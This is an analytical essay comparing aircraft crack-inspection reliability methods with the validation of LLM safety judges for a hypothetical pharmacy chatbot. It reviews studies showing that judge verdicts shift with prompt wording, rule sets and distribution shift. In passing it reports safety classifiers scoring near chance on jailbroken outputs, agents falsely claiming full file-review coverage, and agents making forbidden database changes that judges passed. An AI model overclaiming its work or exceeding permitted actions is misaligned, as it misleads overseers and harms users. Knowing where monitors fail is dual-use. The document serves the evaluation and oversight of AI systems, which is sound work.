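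Good inspectors often fail this test. An inspector with a true POD of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 cracks. Even a pass is compatible with missing almost one crack in ten. The test therefore supports a claim about the detection rate, without anyone having to show that a second run would produce the same hits.

The calculation does require 29 different cracks. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a barrel of red and green apples. Five inspectors who agree that one apple is red know no more about the proportion of red apples in the barrel than one inspector would. Inspecting the same specimens repeatedly therefore shows how consistent the inspectors are but does not enlarge the sample.

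The handbook also calls it a misconception that repeated inspections with the same system improve POD. That seems too sweeping when a different person does the second inspection. In the "Have Cracks" data, some inspectors found cracks that others missed, so a second inspector would have caught some of the first one's misses.

### From detectable size to inspection interval

The Air Force's method starts from the assumption that every inspection has missed something. In the US Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012), engineers must assume that a crack just below the reliably detectable size remains in the part after each inspection. A model of crack growth then predicts how many flight hours it would take to reach the critical size, at which the structure could fail. The next inspection is due after half that time:

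interval = ½ × (time at critical size − time at detectable size)

The US Air Force's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) requires the detectable size to be a90/95 and lists values for common methods. On flat aluminium, the value is 0.25 inches when an inspector moves an eddy current probe by hand, and 0.20 inches when a straight edge guides the probe. A programme has to demonstrate any smaller size it assumes, for example in a trial that follows MIL-HDBK-1823A.

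Suppose the model predicts that a crack takes 6,000 flight hours to grow from 0.25 inches to the critical size, and 7,000 hours from 0.20 inches. The Air Force would inspect every 3,000 hours without the straight edge and every 3,500 hours with it. Heavier use of the aircraft would make the crack grow faster and shorten both intervals.

Because the time between inspections is half the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical size, a crack that becomes detectable between two inspections should be inspected twice before it becomes critical. By the second inspection, it is longer and usually easier to find. If the misses were independent, very few such cracks would be missed both times.

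Repeated inspections are only partly independent. Berens and Hovey give an example of five equally common types of crack, all the same length, with detection probabilities ranging from 0.65 to 0.95 and averaging 0.80. If every crack had the average probability, two inspections would miss 4% of them. With this mixture they would miss 5%, because the cracks that escape the first inspection tend to be the difficult ones. In an extreme case, inspectors might find every crack except the 20% that lie where the probe cannot reach. The average would still be 0.80, but a second inspection would find nothing new.

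Real structures can come close to the extreme case. The Air Force warns that cracks at cold-worked holes (holes strengthened by forcing a tool through them) may tunnel below the surface and stay undetectable until they extend well beyond the edge. Its crack sizes for eddy current inspection therefore apply only where inspectors can see and reach the whole area. It also requires trained inspectors and validated procedures. If inspectors miss a crack of significant size, an investigation must follow, and its findings can lead to changes in the listed sizes.

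### Weaknesses in the numbers

Berens and Hovey doubted that a single 90/95 figure was much use. They simulated many trials of the same inspection system, with a true a90 of 25.4 mm. The 90/95 limit came out above 71 mm in half of the trials and above 380 mm in a tenth of them. Overestimating a90 is safe, but it leads to unnecessary inspections, and nobody running a single trial can tell how large the overestimate is. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) also traces the choice of 90% and 95% to a 1979 paper that called the basis for it arbitrary.

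The figure also leaves out how many cracks there are to find. Berens and Hovey applied one POD curve to two populations of cracks. The chance that a part contained a crack longer than 25 mm and the inspector missed it was 2% when the median crack was 25.4 mm long, and practically zero when the median was 12.7 mm.

NASA had a different problem, which was that people misunderstood its numbers. NASA-STD-5009, now in a 2023 edition, covers inspections of parts whose fracture could be catastrophic. The previous edition lists flaw sizes for five common methods, and certified inspectors can rely on them without taking an individual test. Prosser (2023), a NASA inspection specialist, explains that 95% of inspectors were intended to achieve 90/95 or better at those sizes.

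In *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) traced the sizes back to the early 1970s and found that most did not meet that description. The original analysis had underestimated the detectable sizes and contained mathematical errors, and some values came from undocumented engineering judgement. Many NASA programmes have nonetheless used the sizes successfully, but this is weak evidence that the sizes are correct, since other safety margins may have made up for the errors.

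Trials can also misrepresent how well inspection works in service. The Department of Defense accepts that no affordable trial can test every variable, so parts of the field inspection may go better than the demonstration and others worse. Field records offer a partial check. Heida and Grooteman, in *Airframe Inspection Reliability Using Field Inspection Data*, combined Dutch F-16 inspection records with data on crack growth. When a crack is found, engineers can use a growth curve to estimate its length at an earlier inspection that missed it.

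### Analysis: what an LLM judge has and what it lacks

Crack inspection is a good precedent for the pharmacy in one respect. It shows that a safety argument can use an evaluator whose answers vary, provided the argument relies on a measured detection rate and allows for misses. How much further the comparison holds depends on the conditions that make crack inspection work.

An LLM judge can also be tested on known defects. Pharmacists could collect 29 different answers that recommend too high a dose and mix them with safe ones. If the judge flagged all 29, the pharmacy would have the same 95% confidence that the judge catches more than 90% of similar answers. That confidence would not extend to other kinds of overdose answers. The Department of Defense warns that cracks unlike those in service can make a trial "uselessly easy", and overdoses that pharmacists invent may well be more blatant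 than the chatbot's real mistakes. Published test questions may also have been in the judge's training data, which would make them like specimens an inspector has seen before.

Harm also has no obvious equivalent of crack length. The handbook calls for a "size" that can be measured unambiguously, and the POD curve is useful because detection improves as the danger grows. For dosage errors, the pharmacy could plot the detection rate against the size of the overdose. But the grader in Farrow and colleagues' example gave a hundredfold dose error the same score as a safe answer, so the curve might not rise. For bad advice about when to see a doctor, it is hard to say what the horizontal axis would measure.

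**A fixed procedure** is easier to achieve with a judge than with people, at least if the pharmacy controls the version. The pharmacy can specify the whole configuration, repeat it exactly, and run thousands of trials without fatigue. The ban on changing settings after a demonstration also applies to a judge, and a silent update by the provider would break it. The ban on testing only the best inspector applies too, because a developer who tries ten prompts and reports the one with the best score has done much the same thing.

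**Independence between inspections** is mostly missing when the same judge is run again, which is closer to asking one inspector to look twice than to sending the part to another depot. Reruns can catch harmful answers that the judge missed because of random sampling, but not those it passes every time. A later aircraft inspection is also more likely to find a crack because the crack has grown, an advantage that reruns lack because the text of an answer stays the same.

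The aircraft argument relies on a model of crack growth, and an LLM judge has no equivalent. A small crack does no damage before the next inspection, and fracture mechanics predicts roughly how long it can safely be left. A customer may act on a wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot within minutes. Monthly tests could still catch a recurring fault, but only after some customers had received the bad advice, and no known law gives a safe interval between tests. The pharmacy therefore cannot justify a modest detection rate by promising to test again later.

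*NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, describes how NASA assumes that parts contain flaws below the detection limit and requires the parts to survive their service life despite them. The pharmacy could likewise assume that harmful answers occur at the highest rate its trial cannot rule out, and then show that customers are still protected. A filter on the maximum dose could provide much of that protection against overdoses. For dangerous combinations of medicines, the pharmacy would need another safeguard, such as a pharmacist who approves the answer before the customer sees it.

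## Twelve wordings of one judge prompt: how far a safety score moves

As in crack inspection, the settings used in a demonstration have to stay fixed afterwards. For an LLM judge, these settings include the prompt, and small changes to it can have large effects. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 prompts that asked for much the same judgement. Depending on the prompt, the judge classed between 13.3% and 37.5% of one model's answers as harmful.

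### The 12 prompts

Zhang used HarmBench, a public set of 400 requests for harmful content in seven categories. Six models each answered every request once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer "harmful" or "not harmful" under each of the twelve prompt wordings, at temperature 0. Zhang discarded 4.6% of the 28,812 judgments because the replies did not follow the required format.

All 12 prompts define a harmful answer as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in the request. In half, the judge must split the answer into separate claims and flag the answer if any claim is dangerous, while in the rest it gives one overall verdict. Half assign the judge an expert persona, and the others only state the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, with the same content in different words.

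| Model that gave the answers | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Swing over all 12 prompts (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
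| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and framing. On average, rewording alone moved a model's rate by up to 10.8 percentage points, out of a total swing of 13.4. The deliberate design choices had much less effect. The average rate was 13.6% for prompts that asked for an overall verdict and 10.7% for those that split the answer into claims, and the persona made a difference of 1.5 points.

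One of the prompts without a persona opens with "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness", and another opens with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Neither is obviously stricter, but the judge flagged 17.8% of DeepSeek V3's answers with the first prompt and 35.1% with the second. The paper's appendix prints only these opening instructions, so the rest of the two prompts may also differ.

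The third version of each prompt was usually the strictest. For DeepSeek V3, the third versions gave an average rate of 35.8%, compared with 24.3% for the first and 18.6% for the second. Such a regular pattern suggests that the wording shifts the judge's threshold for harm, though Zhang does not establish why.

Zhang recorded only one verdict per answer and prompt, so the experiment does not measure random variation. But randomness could hardly produce swings this large. Even if 40 of the 400 verdicts were coin flips, the harmful rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

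### Copyright, close rankings and missing labels

Copyright requests seem to cause most of the movement. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate swung by 39.6 points. That is enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points, and the average across the six models moved by about 12. Zhang says this is probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. The swing was 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, and 3.5 for cybercrime. It was zero for harassment because the judge flagged no answers in that category under any prompt.

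Even the smaller swings are a concern. The average harmful rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5%, so a swing of 4.3 points is large in proportion. An even smaller shift of 0.25 points, or five extra flags in 2,000 answers, would defeat the pharmacy's claim.

Clear differences between models remained when the prompt was reworded. DeepSeek V3's lowest rate under any prompt is more than double GPT-4.1's highest. But models with close rankings often swapped places. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts put a pair of models in opposite orders. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in 83.6% of the resamples, and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet in 67.9%. These percentages exaggerate the disorder somewhat, because a pair counts as swapped even if only one of the 12 prompts orders it differently. The average rank correlation between prompts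 was 0.89 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means an identical order. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2 as reliably the safest model, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it swapped places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the resamples.

The study's main weakness is that it lacks human labels. The rates of 13.3% and 37.5% cannot both be right for the same answers, and the experiment does not show which is closer to the truth. Zhang therefore calls such benchmarks "under-specified" rather than inaccurate. The main results also come from one judge model and one benchmark, and the judge graded its own answers along with those of the other five models.

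A supplementary experiment with three judge models adds little evidence. GLM-5 gave higher harmful rates than the other two judges, but it graded only with the third versions of the prompts, which had also raised the rates when Sonnet was the judge. Zhang's check on the discarded replies seems to use data from this second experiment, since it reports a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5's answers instead of 18.6. The check is therefore weak evidence about the main results.

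### Rewording compared with a plain rerun

To find out what rewording costs, an experimenter needs to know how often the judge would have changed its verdict anyway. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured both for 25 judge models on 880 items. The items cover four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each judge saw an item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also saw each instruction a second time unchanged. The cost of rewording is then

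Δ = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical runs

Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when it changed. Its Δ is −20.6 points. Averaged over the judges with usable results, the figures were:

| Task | Kind of verdict | Average Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
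| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Preference | A or B | −4.5 |
| Relevance | A or B | −3.4 |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by company before testing whether these losses were large enough to matter. They chose a threshold of 2 points after seeing the first judge's results. The losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above it, but the evidence for the other two tasks was too weak to tell whether theirs were.

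Much of the instability in the coherence ratings came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the disagreements on the full scale were between neighbouring ratings. A developer who needs only a pass or a fail will therefore get a steadier result by asking the judge for that instead of a five-point rating.

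A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating only 63.0% of the time on identical prompts and 62.8% on reworded ones. Its Δ is almost zero only because its ratings already varied so much when the wording stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

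The same thing happened when they ran Claude Haiku inside an agent harness, software that lets a model work through tasks in batches. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent effect of rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. A developer should measure repeatability in the software that will run the judge.

*JudgeSense* does not test judgements of harm, and it includes no OpenAI models. No one independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. A mismatch is a real risk, since Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark whose faults included a template that reversed the meaning of the answers.

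The loss of 5.7 points on yes-or-no questions looks small beside Zhang's 20-point shift. If a harmful rate moves by 20 points between two prompts, at least 20% of the verdicts must have changed, and more if some changed in the other direction. Part of the gap arises because Zhang reports the most extreme pair of prompts for each model, whereas *JudgeSense* averages over pairs. Whether a short statement is true is probably also a clearer question than whether information is specific enough to be dangerous.

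### Why repeatability figures seem to conflict

Studies that rerun an unchanged prompt report very different results, but the findings are compatible because the judges had different tasks. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 graded a set of saved answers five times and gave five identical verdicts in 98.67% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the choices for a question went against that question's majority, and on the worst question 56% did.

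Task difficulty explains much of the gap. Latif and colleagues asked whether an answer gave real help with a harmful request, and most of the answers clearly did not. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Even so, the judges were steady on about half of the questions, where only 2.9% of choices went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the rest. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

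*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows more precisely where verdicts disagree. Its judge read 774 reports by AI agents that had not finished reviewing a set of files, and decided whether each agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. The judge graded each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Of the 69 reports with split verdicts, 43 were split between leaving the gap out and making a false claim.

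Setting the **temperature** to 0 also cut the rate of minority choices, from 13.3% to 2.8% for one of Yagubyan's judges but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature 0. Only Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively deterministic, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.998, compared with 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

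**The scale and the use of the score** determine whether the remaining noise does harm. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored 30 answers for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Yet the rank correlation stayed near 0.88 between the average scores and the level of sycophancy each answer was written to show.

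The order stayed the same because the answers were so different. They came from three levels of sycophancy, whose average scores in Bohacek and colleagues' larger sample were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5 on a scale from −10 to 10. A one-point error seldom moves an answer from one group to another, but it could easily change whether an answer near a pass mark passes. A stable ranking is therefore weak support for a safety claim that depends on a threshold.

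Aggregate rates hide many changes in individual verdicts. In the study of overclaiming agents, nearly 9% of the reports received split verdicts, but the main rates moved by less than one point when the researchers swapped one set of verdicts for another, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. This cancellation doesn't help a safety case that relies on the judge to block individual answers.

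### What a rerun repeats

A score can also vary because the test produces new answers each time. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, describe a tool in which one model plays the user, a second responds and a third grades the conversation. They ran it ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios and scored each run from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, a single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points from it.

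Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough to estimate a score to within about one point. That seems too optimistic. The ten-run average includes all the runs in the nine-run average, so the two have to be close. If a single run typically misses by 8.3 points and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of the ten-run average is about 3.5 points. That is much better than a single run, but it may not be enough to distinguish two models that are 5 points apart.

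Regrading saved answers does not show how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Latif and colleagues twice had the same models answer the same 200 harmful requests, with matching recorded settings. By the majority of five gradings, one model gave 20 unsafe answers the first time and 11 the second. Regrading saved answers did not reveal this variation, because the judge gave nearly the same verdicts each time. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers therefore needs to generate new answers as well as repeat the grading.

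High agreement can also be almost meaningless when harm is rare. Suppose two runs of the pharmacy's judge each flag 8 of 2,000 answers, but not one answer appears on both lists. The runs agree on 1,984 answers, or 99.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is also about 99.2%, so κ is about zero. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues gave six judges the same answers in six languages and found real cases like this (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026). On questions that included requests for advice in regulated fields, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09.

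The judges in Latif and colleagues' study pass this stricter test. Claude Opus scored 0.96 for chance-corrected agreement with itself, and the other two judges scored 0.92 and 0.89. Agreement between different judges was much lower, from 0.56 to 0.73. On the same answers, Claude Haiku marked about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Opus 11%, so the choice of judge could double the share marked unsafe.

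### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

A prompt also changes when a developer adds a rule. Suppose the pharmacy's judge first checks only for wrong doses, and the pharmacy later adds rules about drug interactions, allergies and urgent symptoms. The wording of the dose rule stays the same, but the judge may apply it differently.

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested this with six judges and 500 conversations. They took 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge checked a conversation against all the rules at once, and also against each rule in a separate call. The researchers repeated every call five times at temperature 1 and averaged the results.

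In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot answered that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together. In another conversation, a slightly drunk user asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the chatbot urged the user to do so. Liao and colleagues report that one judge flagged this advice as possibly encouraging illegal behaviour when given only the relevant rule, but treated it as safe behaviour when given the full set.

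Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards leniency. The affected rules included some that OpenAI ranks as most important, such as preventing imminent harm. When the judges listed a verdict for each rule in the same reply, their overall verdict nearly always matched the list, so the difference arose in how they applied each rule rather than in how they combined the verdicts.

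Liao and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict when checking the rules together differs from the one its separate checks imply. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of that increase would occur even if leniency did not change. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, and the errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm 44% of the time. The comparison of individual rules is therefore stronger evidence of leniency than the overall rate of inconsistency, though neither shows which verdict is correct.

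Telling the judges to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training a judge on its own separate verdicts and rewriting the rules to make their relationships explicit both helped. The safest course for the pharmacy is to treat any addition to the list of rules as a new judge configuration and repeat the tests.

### What averaging can remove

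Developers often respond to a variable judge by running it several times and averaging. This works on only one part of the uncertainty. Suppose a developer draws *n* answers at random, picks one of many reasonable wordings and grades each answer *k* times. Ignoring a smaller term for wordings that affect some answers more than others, the variance of the measured harmful rate is

Var = σ²_item / n + σ²_wording + σ²_sampling / (n × k)

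The first term reflects which answers happen to be in the sample, and more answers reduce it. The second reflects the choice of wording. It contains neither *n* nor *k*, so neither a larger sample nor more reruns will shrink it. The third reflects changes in the judge's verdict when everything else stays the same, and it is the only term that contains *k*.

Zhang's results for DeepSeek V3 give a sense of scale. The average harmful rate over the 12 prompts is 26%, and the 12 rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The experiment has no figure for sampling, so suppose again that 40 of the 400 verdicts are coin flips and that the others never change. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are then:

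| Runs per answer (*k*) | Item | Wording | Sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 0.79 | 9.06 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 0.46 | 9.03 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 0.25 | 9.02 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 0.08 | 9.02 |

Ten runs cut the sampling part by more than two thirds but leave the combined figure almost unchanged. A developer who reported only the sampling part would present the result as accurate to a quarter of a point, although another reasonable prompt might move it by ten points.

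For the same computing time, using different wordings reduces the combined figure much more than repeating one wording. With 12 wordings run once each, the wording part falls from 8.8 to about 2.5 points and the combined figure falls to 3.3, compared with 9.0 for 12 runs of a single wording. This assumes that the 12 prompts are a fair sample of the reasonable ones, which is hard to guarantee when one person writes them all.

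Sampling is a larger part of the problem for verdicts on individual answers, so reruns are worthwhile there. In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 trials to reach 95%. For the harder questions, even 50 trials were not enough. Reruns do not remove the effect of wording, however. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority choice changed in 5 of 20 cases.

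The pharmacy should therefore write several prompts before it sees any results, run all of them on the same 2,000 answers and report every count. If the counts range from 5 to 11 flags, its claim of "fewer than 1%" holds under each wording. If they range from 5 to 20, whether the claim holds depends on the prompt. Averaging the counts would not resolve this, because most of the prompts could be too lenient. The pharmacy would then need pharmacists' labels to estimate each prompt's error rates and correct its count.

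## Judges checked against human labels: errors that repetition does not remove

Pharmacists' labels show how often a judge errs on the answers the pharmacists read. Those error rates may not hold after a distribution shift, when the judge grades items that differ from the ones the developer checked it on. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four dedicated safety classifiers under such shifts. The classifiers did little better than chance, although earlier studies had found that judges of this kind agreed closely with people.

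### Three kinds of shift

Schwinn and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench, the benchmark that Zhang used, and collected answers from four target models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent some requests unmodified and altered others with automated methods for getting past a model's safety training. People labelled 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

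To compare the judges, the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. They give the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. It varied with three things:

- **The source of the prompt.** Adversarial prompts can produce distorted text unlike the answers in validation sets. For one target model, the chance that the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the source.
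- **The model that answered.** HarmBench's own classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.
- **The subject.** Explicit violence may be easier to recognise than subtle propaganda. On the 41 requests that the judges handled best, their average accuracy was 70%.

The effects also interact, so a developer cannot measure each shift separately and add up the results. For example, unmodified requests produced some of the hardest answers to judge from Llama but easier ones from Gemma. Schwinn and colleagues offer the 41 easier requests as a more reliable benchmark, but a safety case that used only those would not test the harms that are hardest to judge.

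Accuracy alone does not show which way a judge errs. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, it is

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

A judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 80% of harmless ones has a balanced accuracy of 55%, and so does one that flags 30% and 20%. The first raises many false alarms, while the second misses most of the harmful answers. For both judges, the number of flags is a poor measure of how much harm there is, because the rates at which they flag harmful and harmless answers differ by only 10 percentage points.

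### Only flagged answers received labels

An automatic judge called StrongREJECT graded every answer first, and people labelled only the ones it flagged, so the labelled answers are not a random sample. The researchers filtered the answers this way to save labour, since most attempts to obtain harmful content fail and one method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

The filter removes the easy cases. Suppose a test produces 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that every judge grades correctly. If another judge grades 55% of the remaining 1,000 correctly, its accuracy is 55% on the filtered set but 95.5% overall. The result of *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore applies to answers that one judge had already misgraded or flagged as harmful, and it does not measure the judges' accuracy over all outputs.

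It also provides little evidence about missed harms, which matter most to the pharmacy. If StrongREJECT passed a harmful answer, no person saw it. The four judges may have missed other harmful answers that the filter caught, but the total number of misses is unknown.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls as the harm score rises. If so, people judged about 78% of the filter's flags to be false alarms. A narrow definition of harm cannot explain this, since the labellers counted an answer as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

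The large number of attempts probably explains part of the 78% figure. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts. The figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but it shows why one flag is weak evidence that an attack succeeded. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

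A similar judge can appear accurate on a different sample if most of the statements in it are harmful. In *RedDebate* (2025), a LlamaGuard classifier agreed with human labels on 87% of 315 statements from debates between models about HarmBench requests. The classifier's published precision and recall imply that roughly 80% of the statements were harmful, so a judge that flagged everything would have agreed with about 80% of the labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments in *Reliability without Validity*, and they also warn that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate.

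All four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* date from 2024. The experiment does not show how well a general-purpose model from 2026 would grade the same answers, so it would be unfair to assume that such a model would do as badly.

The gap between repeatability and accuracy is still wide in more recent work on a different task. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 runs by AI agents handling airline and retail customers. An LLM judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. That scoring compares the final database with a correct one. In 11 runs the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple program that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11. Eleven cases are too few for a precise error rate, but the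 result supports pairing the pharmacy's judge with a conventional dose checker.

### Changed definitions and unchanged verdicts

The pharmacy might try to correct its judge by writing a better definition of harm into the prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such definitions affect the verdicts of 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three dedicated safety classifiers. One of its datasets contains 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. People had labelled each request by subject and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any definition based on those two labels.

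Under one altered definition, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under another, any mention of a listed subject counted as unsafe, even in a request for neutral information. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these definitions, but on average they changed about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. They were about as accurate with or without the ordinary definition in the prompt.

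Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers kept the same rules but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges could also apply a definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. But under that definition, the Claude models and one small model got 15% to 45% of the verdicts wrong when the material was harmful in the ordinary sense. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges learn a distinction between safe and unsafe in training that a prompt cannot easily change.

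New facts had more effect when the judges knew little about the subject. The researchers wrote 194 requests with slang or events from after July 2024. Adding short explanations to these requests raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Similar explanations did not consistently help with the multilingual requests, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms.

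A pharmacy's judge might therefore make good use of a note about a new medicine but give too little weight to a recall notice for a familiar one. That is a guess, since the study did not test medical advice, and newer models may follow instructions better. The pharmacy can easily check by removing its definition of harm from the prompt and grading the same answers again. If few verdicts change, the judge may not be using that definition. The calibration set then needs answers that would get different verdicts under the pharmacy's definition and the common one, because in ordinary cases both lead to the same verdict.

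### MagicSchool's 21 judges

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to find faults in its products' answers. Its analysts review the flags and decide whether to change a product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms came to take up most of the analysts' attention. A second judge re-examined about 140,000 flags from six months of use and confirmed only 6% of them. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the answers had not become worse.

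MagicSchool reconfigured 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of fault. Sixteen now grade an answer up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run fails it. Grading stops as soon as one run passes the answer, which saves money. The other five judges still use a single run. The company also chose a model for each judge and rewrote many of the rubrics so that an answer fails only for clear and serious faults.

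On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real faults among them rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. Repeated runs seem to have contributed much less than the new rubrics did. In an early trial with three of the judges, requiring three unanimous runs instead of one cut flags by only about 40%. The readability judge, which uses a single run, went from flagging 11.3% of cases to flagging none.

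These figures probably make the new system look somewhat better than it is. MagicSchool chose the configurations by testing them on the same 2,482 cases, with no separate set for the final measurement. The audit of the old flags relied partly on fixed rules, whereas people checked all the new flags. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the answers and is also the model for 12 of the 21 judges.

Six of the new rubrics also change what counts as a failure, because they fail an answer only if the fault dominates it. MagicSchool did not apply this rule to student safety or factual accuracy, and the pharmacy should not apply it to doses, because one wrong number in an otherwise excellent answer can poison a child.

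### What unanimity does to the error rates

Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones on a single run. If errors were independent across runs, the chance that *k* runs all flagged an answer would be 0.9^*k* for a harmful one and 0.05^*k* for a safe one. If every run made the same mistakes, repetition would leave both rates unchanged.

| Rule | Harmful answers flagged | Safe answers flagged |
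|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 5% |
| All three runs must flag, independent errors | 72.9% | 0.0125% |
| All five runs must flag, independent errors | 59.0% | 0.00003% |
| All three or five runs must flag, fully shared errors | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three runs may flag, independent errors | 99.9% | 14.3% |

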